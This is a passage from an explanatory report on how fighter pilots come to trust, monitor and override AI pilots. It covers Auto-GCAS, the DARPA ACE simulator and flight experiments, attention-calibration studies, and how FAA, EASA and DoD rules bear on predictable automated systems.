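Pilots in ordinary squadrons seem to have been more forgiving. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's early years in service and found that most trusted it about as much as it deserved. To the researchers' surprise, activations had not hurt its reputation, and pilots tended to blame faults on the hardware. By then engineers had built the nuisance budget into the software, so these pilots had a better system than the early testers did. Most of them may never have felt it act, since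 only about 12% of the 142 operational pilots in a separate survey reported an activation.

Lyons and colleagues also saw a risk in the chevrons. A pilot who can see exactly how close she is to an automatic pull-up might fly nearer to the ground than she would without them. The field interviews supported this concern, as Ho and colleagues found that the cue could change how pilots fly on operations. A forward look might have a similar effect on a battle manager. If the line turns red only when danger is close, she may wait for that and stop questioning the agent's earlier choices.

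Pilots can deactivate Auto-GCAS during a pull-up with a paddle switch on the stick, but the designers limited how much they can steer against it. Mark Skoog of NASA, quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, said that overriding the system for 0.3 seconds had lost hundreds of feet of height in some tests. The designers therefore let pilots add only pitch during the recovery, not roll or yaw. A brief correction could do similar harm to an AI pilot's manoeuvre, whereas disengaging the AI completely at least makes it clear who is flying.

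Niedober and colleagues report that 65% of the test pilots chose level 7 on a ten-level scale as the most automation they would be comfortable with in Auto-GCAS. At that level the computer does the whole job without asking permission and then has to tell the human what it did. A test pilot in Zhang's interviews, by contrast, wanted to be involved before his aircraft did anything automatically. Auto-GCAS acts rarely, briefly and only to prevent a crash, so a pilot's acceptance of it is weak evidence that she would let software manoeuvre the aircraft for a whole fight.

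### A game in the "bathtub"

To study that longer kind of trust, ACE gave pilots something else to do. SoarTech led the first phase of the work, with the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, Collins Aerospace and Raytheon. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that the team modelled trust from the pilots' interactions with the system and from physiological data. The next step was to compare that trust with how well the software could fight.

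Halpern watched one session at Iowa in May 2021. An Air National Guard pilot climbed into a simulator with controls that copied those of an F-16. Tom Schnell, the laboratory's director, attached electrodes to record the pilot's heart activity, and the pilot put on a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker inside. The team had told him only that software would fly the aircraft while he played a simple video game on the display panel.

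In the game, which stood in for battle management, the pilot had to use eight blue aircraft to shoot down eight red ones. Meanwhile, the software fought a separate opponent in the view around him. The eye tracker measured when he looked up from the game to check on the fight, and for how long. If he thought the software was about to do something dangerous, he could stop the engagement by paddling off. Each engagement started with a countdown, and after he paddled off the team reset the computer and began another. He did not know that the researchers had set up some engagements for him to win and others to put his aircraft in danger.

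In the first one, the opponent got behind him and prepared to shoot, and he called "Paddle". The session lasted about 40 minutes. Afterwards Katharine Woodruff, a researcher working with SoarTech, asked why he had also stopped an engagement when he was in no immediate danger. He said he could have let it continue to see what happened, but he judged that the opponent was starting to turn towards him.

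He also paddled off when his aircraft had a chance of reaching a good attacking position. "I wanted to basically figure out my limits with the A.I.," he told Woodruff. The graduate student who had helped design the experiment told him the software had been performing well enough to keep him alive. If the Air Force wanted to make him a battle manager, the student said, it would have to push his behaviour in the opposite direction.

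The student knew how the engagements had been set up, but the pilot saw an opponent turning towards him and had to guess how the software would respond. A line showing the agent's next turn might have reassured him. Testing a new agent's limits in a simulator is also sensible, because taking over there does no harm. In a real fight, taking over at that moment could lose a good position and leave the blue aircraft without instructions.

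Woodruff said most pilots in the study trusted the software when it behaved well and took over when it did not. One exception was a pilot who had recently ejected from an aircraft and was deeply suspicious of the technology. Halpern's account, as Low reproduces it, does not include how many disengagements were correct and how many were mistaken, so it is hard to tell how good the pilots' judgement was.

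Mistaken disengagements are hard to count because once a pilot disengages the agent, nobody sees what it would have done. In a simulator, researchers can restart the fight from the same moment and let the agent finish it. After a live flight, they would have to simulate the rest of the fight and guess what the opponent would have done.

### What a look outside means

The researchers treated a look away from the game as a possible sign of distrust, because a passenger who doesn't trust the driver will watch the road instead of reading a book. But fighter pilots train for years to keep looking outside, and they may do so out of habit even if they trust the software. Someone wearing a new headset might also look around out of curiosity, or because the game has gone quiet.

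A pilot who never looks up may be too busy with the game, rather than trusting the agent. In a real aircraft she can also feel turns through the seat, so she can follow some of the flying while looking at the map.

A simple average also ignores when pilots watch the fight. If two pilots each watch it 20% of the time, they get the same score, even if one looks up whenever the opponent comes close and the other looks at random and misses every close pass. The first pilot is supervising much better. The Army's 2026 study had a similar problem, because it counted less watching as better-calibrated trust.

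Heart rate and sweating are ambiguous too, because effort and high g can raise them, just as distrust can. Researchers can partly resolve this by combining several signals and asking pilots afterwards about their trust, but a pilot's answer may depend heavily on how the last engagement ended.

### The same work in real flight

The Iowa team also ran the experiment in flight. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports on nine evaluation pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots worked on a "mission manager" task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, how hard they were working and how well they did the task.

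Highland and colleagues concluded that three measures could indicate a pilot's trust during a flight: whether she disengaged the agent, how much of her visual attention went to checking on it, and her workload. They took a comparison with traditional trust ratings as support, which makes it more likely that the measures reflect how much a pilot says she trusts the agent. They left it to future work to classify the measured trust as too much, too little or about right.

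This experiment is still much closer to a battle manager's situation than the airline and desktop experiments were, because the pilots were in a moving aircraft, had another task and could feel the turns. But there were only nine pilots, so one who was unusually suspicious could have a large effect on the results.

Pilot workload probably changes during a fight. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), a master's thesis supervised by Schnell, investigated which phases raise it. Thompson considered factors in the fight, such as the aircraft's distance and relative positions, and factors in the cockpit, such as the pilot's number of tasks and the information she received. The public abstract does not list the phases that raised workload. If workload rises when the aircraft are close, the pilot would have the least attention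 to spare just when forecasts of the agent's path become unreliable.

### A system that directs attention

Smith and Schnell (2026) ran the most direct test of help for a battle manager. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, published in January and partly funded by ACE, describes their test of an "attention calibration system" meant to help a pilot divide her attention between the software and her other tasks without adding much workload.

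The pilots rode through live aerial combat manoeuvres with agents whose control of the aircraft was simulated. This lets researchers put people through real turns without relying on an experimental agent to fly safely. The pilots worked on non-flying tasks related to the fight, with and without the attention system. Smith and Schnell measured eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, overall task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

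These results are encouraging, but the published abstract gives only their direction. It omits the number of pilots, the size of the changes, and whether the system directed attention with light, sound, touch or something else. It also does not specify who or what really flew the aircraft, or whether the pilots knew. If they believed software was flying, their reactions are more likely to carry over to a real AI pilot.

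A system like this could plausibly save a pilot much of the time she spends checking the flying. Suppose, for illustration, that she looks once every four seconds for 1.2 seconds, which takes 18 seconds of every minute. If a reliable cue prompted her to look only three times a minute, she would spend 3.6 seconds and have more than 14 seconds extra for her other work. This gain would depend on the cue appearing whenever she needed to look. If it failed to appear, a pilot who had stopped checking on her own would be poorly prepared to respond.

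The rise in trust is harder to interpret than the rise in performance. If the researchers estimated trust partly from how little a pilot looked at the flying, a system that prompted her to look back at her own task would raise the score even if she trusted the agent no more than before. It would be more informative to know whether pilots caught more or fewer of the agent's mistakes with the system.

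### Correcting misplaced trust

Smith and Schnell tried to guide a pilot's attention. A related idea is to detect when her trust is wrong and then correct it. Taylor borrows a definition of misplaced trust from Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada, two researchers in Japan, that compares three probabilities:

- *P*ₐᵤₜₒ is the chance that the agent will do the task successfully.
- *P*ₘₐₙ is the chance that the person would do it successfully by hand.
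- *P*ₜᵣᵤₛₜ is the person's own estimate of the agent's chance.

A person trusts too much if *P*ₜᵣᵤₛₜ > *P*ₘₐₙ > *P*ₐᵤₜₒ, and too little if *P*ₜᵣᵤₛₜ < *P*ₘₐₙ < *P*ₐᵤₜₒ. In both cases her mistaken estimate leads her to choose the worse pilot. The figures below are invented.

| Agent's real chance | Pilot's own chance | Her estimate of the agent | What she is likely to do | Correction needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
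| 40% | 60% | 80% | Leave the agent flying | Yes, she trusts it too much |
| 80% | 60% | 40% | Take over | Yes, she trusts it too little |
| 80% | 60% | 95% | Leave the agent flying | No, although she overrates it |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | Take over | No, although she underrates it |

This definition is practical because it excludes errors that don't change what the pilot does, but it also leaves out what she gives up by taking over. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of winning the dogfight and the pilot has a 65% chance. If she thinks the agent has a 70% chance and lets it fly, she trusts it too much by this definition. But flying the aircraft herself would mean she had to stop directing the others, which could outweigh the five percentage points she gained. For a battle manager, the comparison should cover the whole mission.

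The three probabilities are also hard to measure in flight. Taylor's team planned to have an independent program estimate the agent's chances from its past results in similar situations, so that the visor could show, for instance, a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The team found this difficult to compute and thought it would probably have to combine the agent's own assessment with an outside one. An unfamiliar fight would offer few similar cases to learn from. The pilot's trust would have to be inferred from ambiguous signals, such as her glances outside the cockpit.

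Once a system has detected misplaced trust, designers can change the display or what the AI does. Okamura and Yamada tried the first approach in a 2020 online experiment, where people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. They could rely on the drone's automatic inspection, which bad weather could make less reliable, or inspect the roads themselves. When someone's choices suggested misplaced trust, the system showed one of four kinds of cue. According to Taylor's summary, all four improved trust calibration compared with no cue.

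The researchers recommended showing such cues only when trust clearly needs correcting, which would suit a crowded visor. But comparing the cues with no cue does not show that occasional cues work better than constant ones. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter found that people calibrated their trust better when they saw a continuously updated trend in a system's confidence than when they were told only its overall reliability. Pothole inspectors also have more time to reconsider a decision than pilots in a dogfight.

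In Taylor's view, a cue of this kind sometimes has to lower the pilot's trust in the agent, even though a company trying to sell the agent may not welcome that. He also warns that the display can lower trust when the agent is flying well. For example, a forecast line that jumps about might make a steady agent look erratic.

The other approach is to change the AI's behaviour. An agent could keep a larger distance from the opponent when the pilot seems uneasy, or choose a familiar turn over an equally good one that would look strange to her. Auto-GCAS uses a fixed version of this idea, since its designers chose a recovery that pilots already knew.

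In a dogfight, an agent that flew in a familiar way could lose the advantage that made it worth having, and an enemy pilot would find it easier to predict. An agent that changed its manoeuvres according to the pilot's heart rate or gaze would also be harder for her to learn. She might see it fly cautiously while she watches it closely, and conclude that it always flies that way. Changing the agent's behaviour makes more sense when the pilot has good reason to be uneasy, such as when the agent leaves too little room for error.

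### Several machines to follow

In November 2024, Lockheed Martin and the Iowa laboratory announced flights with two AI-controlled L-29 jets. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* reports that a battle manager in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to the L-29s, which then worked together against two mock enemy jets, with simulated sensors and weapons. It was the third test in the series and the first in which a human directed the AI agents in real time.

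The Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) calls the demonstration successful, and it did show that one person in the air could give such orders. The published accounts contain no measurements of the battle manager's workload or ability to predict what the two jets would do. The battle manager was also in a different aircraft from the agents. Someone in that position does not feel the agents' turns and is not in danger if one of them hits the ground, so she can check their flying less often than her own aircraft's.

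The difference matters because the time spent checking adds up quickly. The table assumes each look takes 1.2 seconds, the time the experienced fighter pilots took to check a cockpit switch.

| AI-flown aircraft | Visual time needed to check each one every 4 seconds | Time between looks at the same aircraft, if checking takes 30% of visual time | Pairs of aircraft that could get in each other's way |
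| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 4 s | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 8 s | 1 |
| 4 | 120% | 16 s | 6 |
| 8 | 240% | 32 s | 28 |

A pilot cannot follow the turns of four fighters this way. One look at a shared map may take in more than one aircraft, but their forecast lines would cross, and the pilot would have to work out which line belonged to which aircraft. If each aircraft had its own monitor, eight aircraft would also produce about eight times as many false alerts as one.

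An experiment with slower drones suggests the same. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 28 people, five of whom had experience with drones, as they searched for tornado survivors on a simulated map of Houston. The participants directed four drones in some missions and eight in others, and did significantly worse with eight. The search area also grew from 1.85 to 3.60 square miles in the eight-drone missions, so the extra drones were only part of the added work. Hartzler and colleagues cite earlier research that put the practical limit at four drones if one person actively controls them all.

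The system also suggested flight paths, which switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants rated their trust during the mission, and they more often acted as if they trusted the suggestions when they reported high trust. Asking people to rate their trust while they work can therefore be useful, but each rating is an extra task, which a pilot in a dogfight is unlikely to want.

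Two years later, the same company, CAE, moved the work into an F-16 simulator. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience attack air defences with four drone wingmen, which they directed from a tablet. The tablet showed a confidence score for each suspected target, based on the drones' combined sensor data, and participants were to treat any target scoring above 80% as real. In some missions, many of the scores were wrong. Participants could check the scores against each drone's own sensor data, but in the harder missions they also had to steer around fishing boats that turned hostile.

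Scielzo and Lin again found that trust ratings were informative about participants' behaviour. They also tried to measure trust through physical signals, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors and much of the data was lost. Heart-rate variability was the main physical measure they could still use. A display that adapts to a pilot's trust would need to record those signals reliably in a real cockpit.

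The experiment concerned trust in the wingmen's advice about targets, and participants did not have to predict the wingmen's turns. That may be the right focus for aircraft the pilot is not aboard. She needs to know which target each wingman will attack and whether it has interpreted her order correctly. Its next bank angle matters mainly if it is flying close to her.

When researchers interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about a future robotic wingman, many expected it to add to an already heavy workload. They also doubted its reliability and disliked having no human decision-maker on board. Michael Atwood of General Atomics, which builds drones for the US Air Force, tried controlling a drone from a tablet in a jet. The War Zone reports that he found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about the other aircraft. An AI pilot could fly the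 jet for him, but he would then have to monitor the AI as well.

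## What do the rules require an automated system to tell its crew?

To sell an airliner in the United States, a company must show under 14 CFR 25.1302 that the cockpit equipment behaves predictably and that the crew can intervene. This is probably the closest that binding aviation law comes to requiring a system to show the crew what it will do next. The rule does not mention AI, contains no times or error rates, and does not apply to fighters.

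### "Predictable and unambiguous"

The rule as it stood in August 2026, in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, covers equipment that pilots use from their normal seats. It has five main demands:

- The crew must have the information they need for their tasks, in a clear form and with suitable precision.
- They must be able to reach and use it in a way that fits the urgency, frequency and length of those tasks.
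- If safety depends on it, they must be able to tell what effect their own actions have had on the aircraft.
- Any behaviour of the equipment that matters to operations must be "predictable and unambiguous" and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task.
- As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the mistakes that people are likely to make with it.

The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can work safely with each system, both alone and in combination with the others.

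The requirement about the crew's own actions is relevant to the crash of Asiana flight 214, where the trainee pilot pulled back the thrust levers without realising that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed. But the FAA published the rule in May 2013, two months before the crash and 18 years after the 777 entered service.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) document *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* includes the European counterpart, CS 25.1302, whose wording is almost the same. According to DOT's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, one purpose of the American version was to remove differences between American and European standards.

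Neither text defines "predictable". The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) gives manufacturers recommendations on controls, displays and system behaviour. EASA's equivalent, AMC 25.1302, advises designers to show the crew what an automated system is doing, what it is trying to achieve and which future states it has scheduled. This advice is close to Wiener's three questions. Manufacturers may comply in other ways.

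Unlike an autopilot with an armed mode, a learned agent that picks one command at a time has no scheduled future state, so its display could show only a forecast, which is less certain.

### A plan that changes every second

Suppose an AI pilot recalculates its plan once a second, with a 20% chance each time of reversing the direction of the next turn. The chance that the displayed turn stays unchanged is 64% after two recalculations (0.8²) and 41% after four, so the display would be hard to call predictable over four seconds. For a 95% chance of no change over those four seconds, the chance of a reversal at each recalculation would have to be about 1.3%.

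An aircraft can still be predictable while its plan changes. If every version of the plan has the fighter rolling left for the next two seconds, the pilot can predict those two seconds however often the software revises the rest. The rule covers only behaviour that matters to operations, so a plan that the agent drops before flying any of it could count as internal logic, which the crew don't need to know. Drawing every version might make the display ambiguous. A forecast line that stops where the possible paths separate seems to fit the rule better.

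Whether pilots find the agent predictable also depends on what they have seen it do in training. If engineers retrain the agent and it starts turning differently, evidence that the old version was predictable may no longer apply.

Intervention is harder to judge. A paddle switch always gives the pilot control, but if she uses it at 80 degrees of bank, after looking at a map for several seconds, she has to recover the aircraft before she can do anything else. Commanding the agent to roll level or break off the attack while it keeps flying might suit her task better. The A330 assistant described earlier had no such option and switched off completely when a pilot intervened.

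### How much authority the AI has

EASA has gone further than the FAA in working out what these ideas mean for machine learning. In a concept paper of March 2024, called Issue 02, EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have:

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, augmentation | The person, whose work hardly changes | A better display of nearby traffic |
| 1B, assistance | The person, with advice from the AI | Suggesting where to divert |
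| 2A, cooperation | The AI does a preset share of the work, and the person can override it at any time | Setting up the aircraft for landing |
| 2B, collaboration | The AI and the person discuss plans and can divide the work differently as they go | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, advanced automation | The AI, with a person who overrides it only when needed | One person on the ground managing several drones |
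| 3B, advanced automation | The AI alone | A fully autonomous flight |

When an AI pilot flies with a human battle manager on board, her work is closer to EASA's Level 3A, where nobody watches permanently, than to Level 2. EASA expects a Level 2 user to keep full oversight, and a battle manager who glances at the flying for one second in every ten does not have full oversight. The arrangement still resembles Level 2 because she remains responsible and can override the AI at any time. A manufacturer might prefer to claim Level 2, for which more guidance exists.

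In a conference paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Eye-tracking could help answer that for a battle manager. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The paper lists a Level 0 for software that processes information without interacting with a user or influencing decisions.

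Issue 02 would not have allowed an AI pilot to fly passengers in any case. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and leaves reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error, for later. EASA also said it would not initially accept machine learning in components at the two most demanding safety levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. An agent with full control of an airliner would presumably fall under one of them.

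### What to explain, and when

Issue 02 also sets objectives for the AI's explanations, which should let the user judge whether its action is appropriate. An explanation might include the AI's goal, the circumstances it took into account, the sources of its data or the trade-offs it made. For a break turn, the explanation could include the missile, the sensor that detected it and the wingman blocking a turn the other way.

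The amount of detail should depend on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. EASA recommends short explanations when time is critical and fuller ones when the user has little to do. It adds that someone who trusts the system may accept less detail. That may be true, but a display that showed less to users who trusted it more would be risky, because a pilot who trusted the agent too much would see the least of the information that could correct her.

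EASA calls what a user learns in training "latent explainability", because she can use it later to work out why the system did something. In flight, she should get information before any action that affects the conduct of the operation, such as lowering the landing gear, partly so that the action does not startle her. The more short-term and tactical the information, the more EASA wants it to come before the action. But EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when time is critical.

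A hard turn in a dogfight is both tactical and time-critical, so both of these pieces of advice apply. The system can follow both by showing the pilot the next action before the turn and the reason afterwards. EASA does not specify how many seconds before the action the information should arrive, but it wants a Level 2A system to leave the user enough time to check or veto a decision. It also wants the system to use a sense that is not already busy, such as touch when the user is listening to the radio.

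Explanations also have to be valid. EASA offers methods for showing that a system meets most of its other objectives on explanations, but not this one. Engineers could test validity in a simulator. If the display gives a missile as the reason for a left turn, they can remove the missile and run the same moment again. If the agent still turns left, the missile was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

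### What was binding in autumn 2026

As of September 2026, none of EASA's objectives for explanations was a general legal requirement. EASA publishes such papers to give companies an early view of what it may expect, as it explained when it released the first one. The papers can still affect a particular aircraft through special conditions, which are requirements that a regulator writes for one project. EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0, published in 2023, reports that EASA had already applied the papers this way.

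EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, they respond to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a general framework that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply to individual fields of aviation. The first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the public comment period had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal.

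EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends EASA's guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, which is used to train many AI pilots.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable. Displaying what the AI will do next would not fully meet that objection, because it can show a pilot where a neural network is about to steer without showing why.

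The FAA's guidance is less detailed. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in 2024, requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The roadmap's principles, as listed by Airways, include introducing AI gradually, treating it as a tool and not a person, and distinguishing between AI that has finished learning and AI that continues to learn in service. The last distinction matters because an agent that keeps learning could stop behaving as its pilots expect.

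The FAA's roadmap has no dates for these steps. In its own roadmap, EASA expects pilot assistance and human-AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050, according to *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024).

Later US documents do not set requirements for what an automated system must tell its crew. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates ways to verify such software, but is research, not policy. DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) covers the department's own use of AI, not aircraft.

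### Rules for armed aircraft

Military services certify their own aircraft, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

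"Status" describes the present. A light marked "AI engaged" and a paddle switch that pilots are trained to use might meet those requirements without showing the pilot the aircraft's next turn.

The directive also concerns weapons more than flying. A system counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In ACE, the human chooses the targets, so an armed version would probably count as semi-autonomous. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it probably doesn't apply to test flights with simulated weapons.

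The directive also requires weapon systems to work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, which could lead to a more useful test. If the Pentagon applied that standard to a forward look, engineers would have to check the forecasts against a human opponent trying to surprise the agent. Forecasts tested only against a scripted opponent could look far more accurate than they are.

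Some military standards contain more numbers. MIL-STD-1472, the Pentagon's general standard for human engineering, has criteria for details such as character size and alarm loudness. Designers could use it to make a forecast line legible, but would still have to decide how far ahead the line should reach. The European Defence Agency defines controllability as a property that lets a human or another outside agent intervene in an AI system. It refers readers to two international technical documents for ways to measure controllability.

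### Measurements and judgement

Regulators could turn several of these phrases into experiments, but someone would still have to decide what result is good enough.

| Requirement | Possible measurement | What is left to judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable behaviour (25.1302) | Freeze a simulator and have pilots mark where the aircraft will be in four seconds | How large an error is acceptable |
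| Information that fits the urgency of the task (25.1302) | Share of changed manoeuvres that pilots miss while working on a map | How demanding the map task should be |
| Ability to intervene (25.1302) | Time from the first visible sign of danger to a safe flight path | Which dangers to test |
| Relevant explanation (EASA) | Share of good manoeuvres that pilots allow and bad ones they stop | Which kind of mistake is worse |
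| Understandable to trained operators (3000.09) | Correct answers about the display after a set course | How much training to assume |

Intervention time should be measured until the aircraft is safe, not just until the pilot presses the switch to disengage the automation. If she presses it after two seconds and takes three more to recover from the turn, the intervention took five seconds.

Regulators have good reason to word these rules flexibly. The FAA's 1977 alerting rule prescribed coloured lights, and the agency later had to rewrite it for modern displays. A rule that required a four-second forecast could also become outdated. A manufacturer could comply with it by drawing a long predicted path that was often wrong in a close fight. A rule that used the word "predictable" would at least let a regulator reject that display.

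But without numbers, a manufacturer can rely on its own assumptions about how pilots will respond, as Boeing did with MCAS. A time limit would not have prevented that mistake unless it came with realistic test conditions. Auto-GCAS is a better model, because its designers set their nuisance budget from tests with pilots and then built the system to meet it.

The stronger option is probably to keep the flexible rule and make each manufacturer commit to numbers before testing starts. Each manufacturer would state how far ahead its display predicts, how often the forecast may be wrong and how many dangerous changes a busy pilot may miss. The regulator could reject figures that were too easy to meet.

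Proving such figures would take many pilots. Suppose pilots may miss no more than 5% of dangerous manoeuvres, and each pilot gets only one surprise, since people tend to notice more after the first. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, a manufacturer would need 59 pilots in a row to catch the manoeuvre, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, it would need 299. The Iowa team's flight experiment on trust had nine pilots. Even if all nine caught a dangerous manoeuvre, the true miss rate could still be as high as 28% at the same confidence level.
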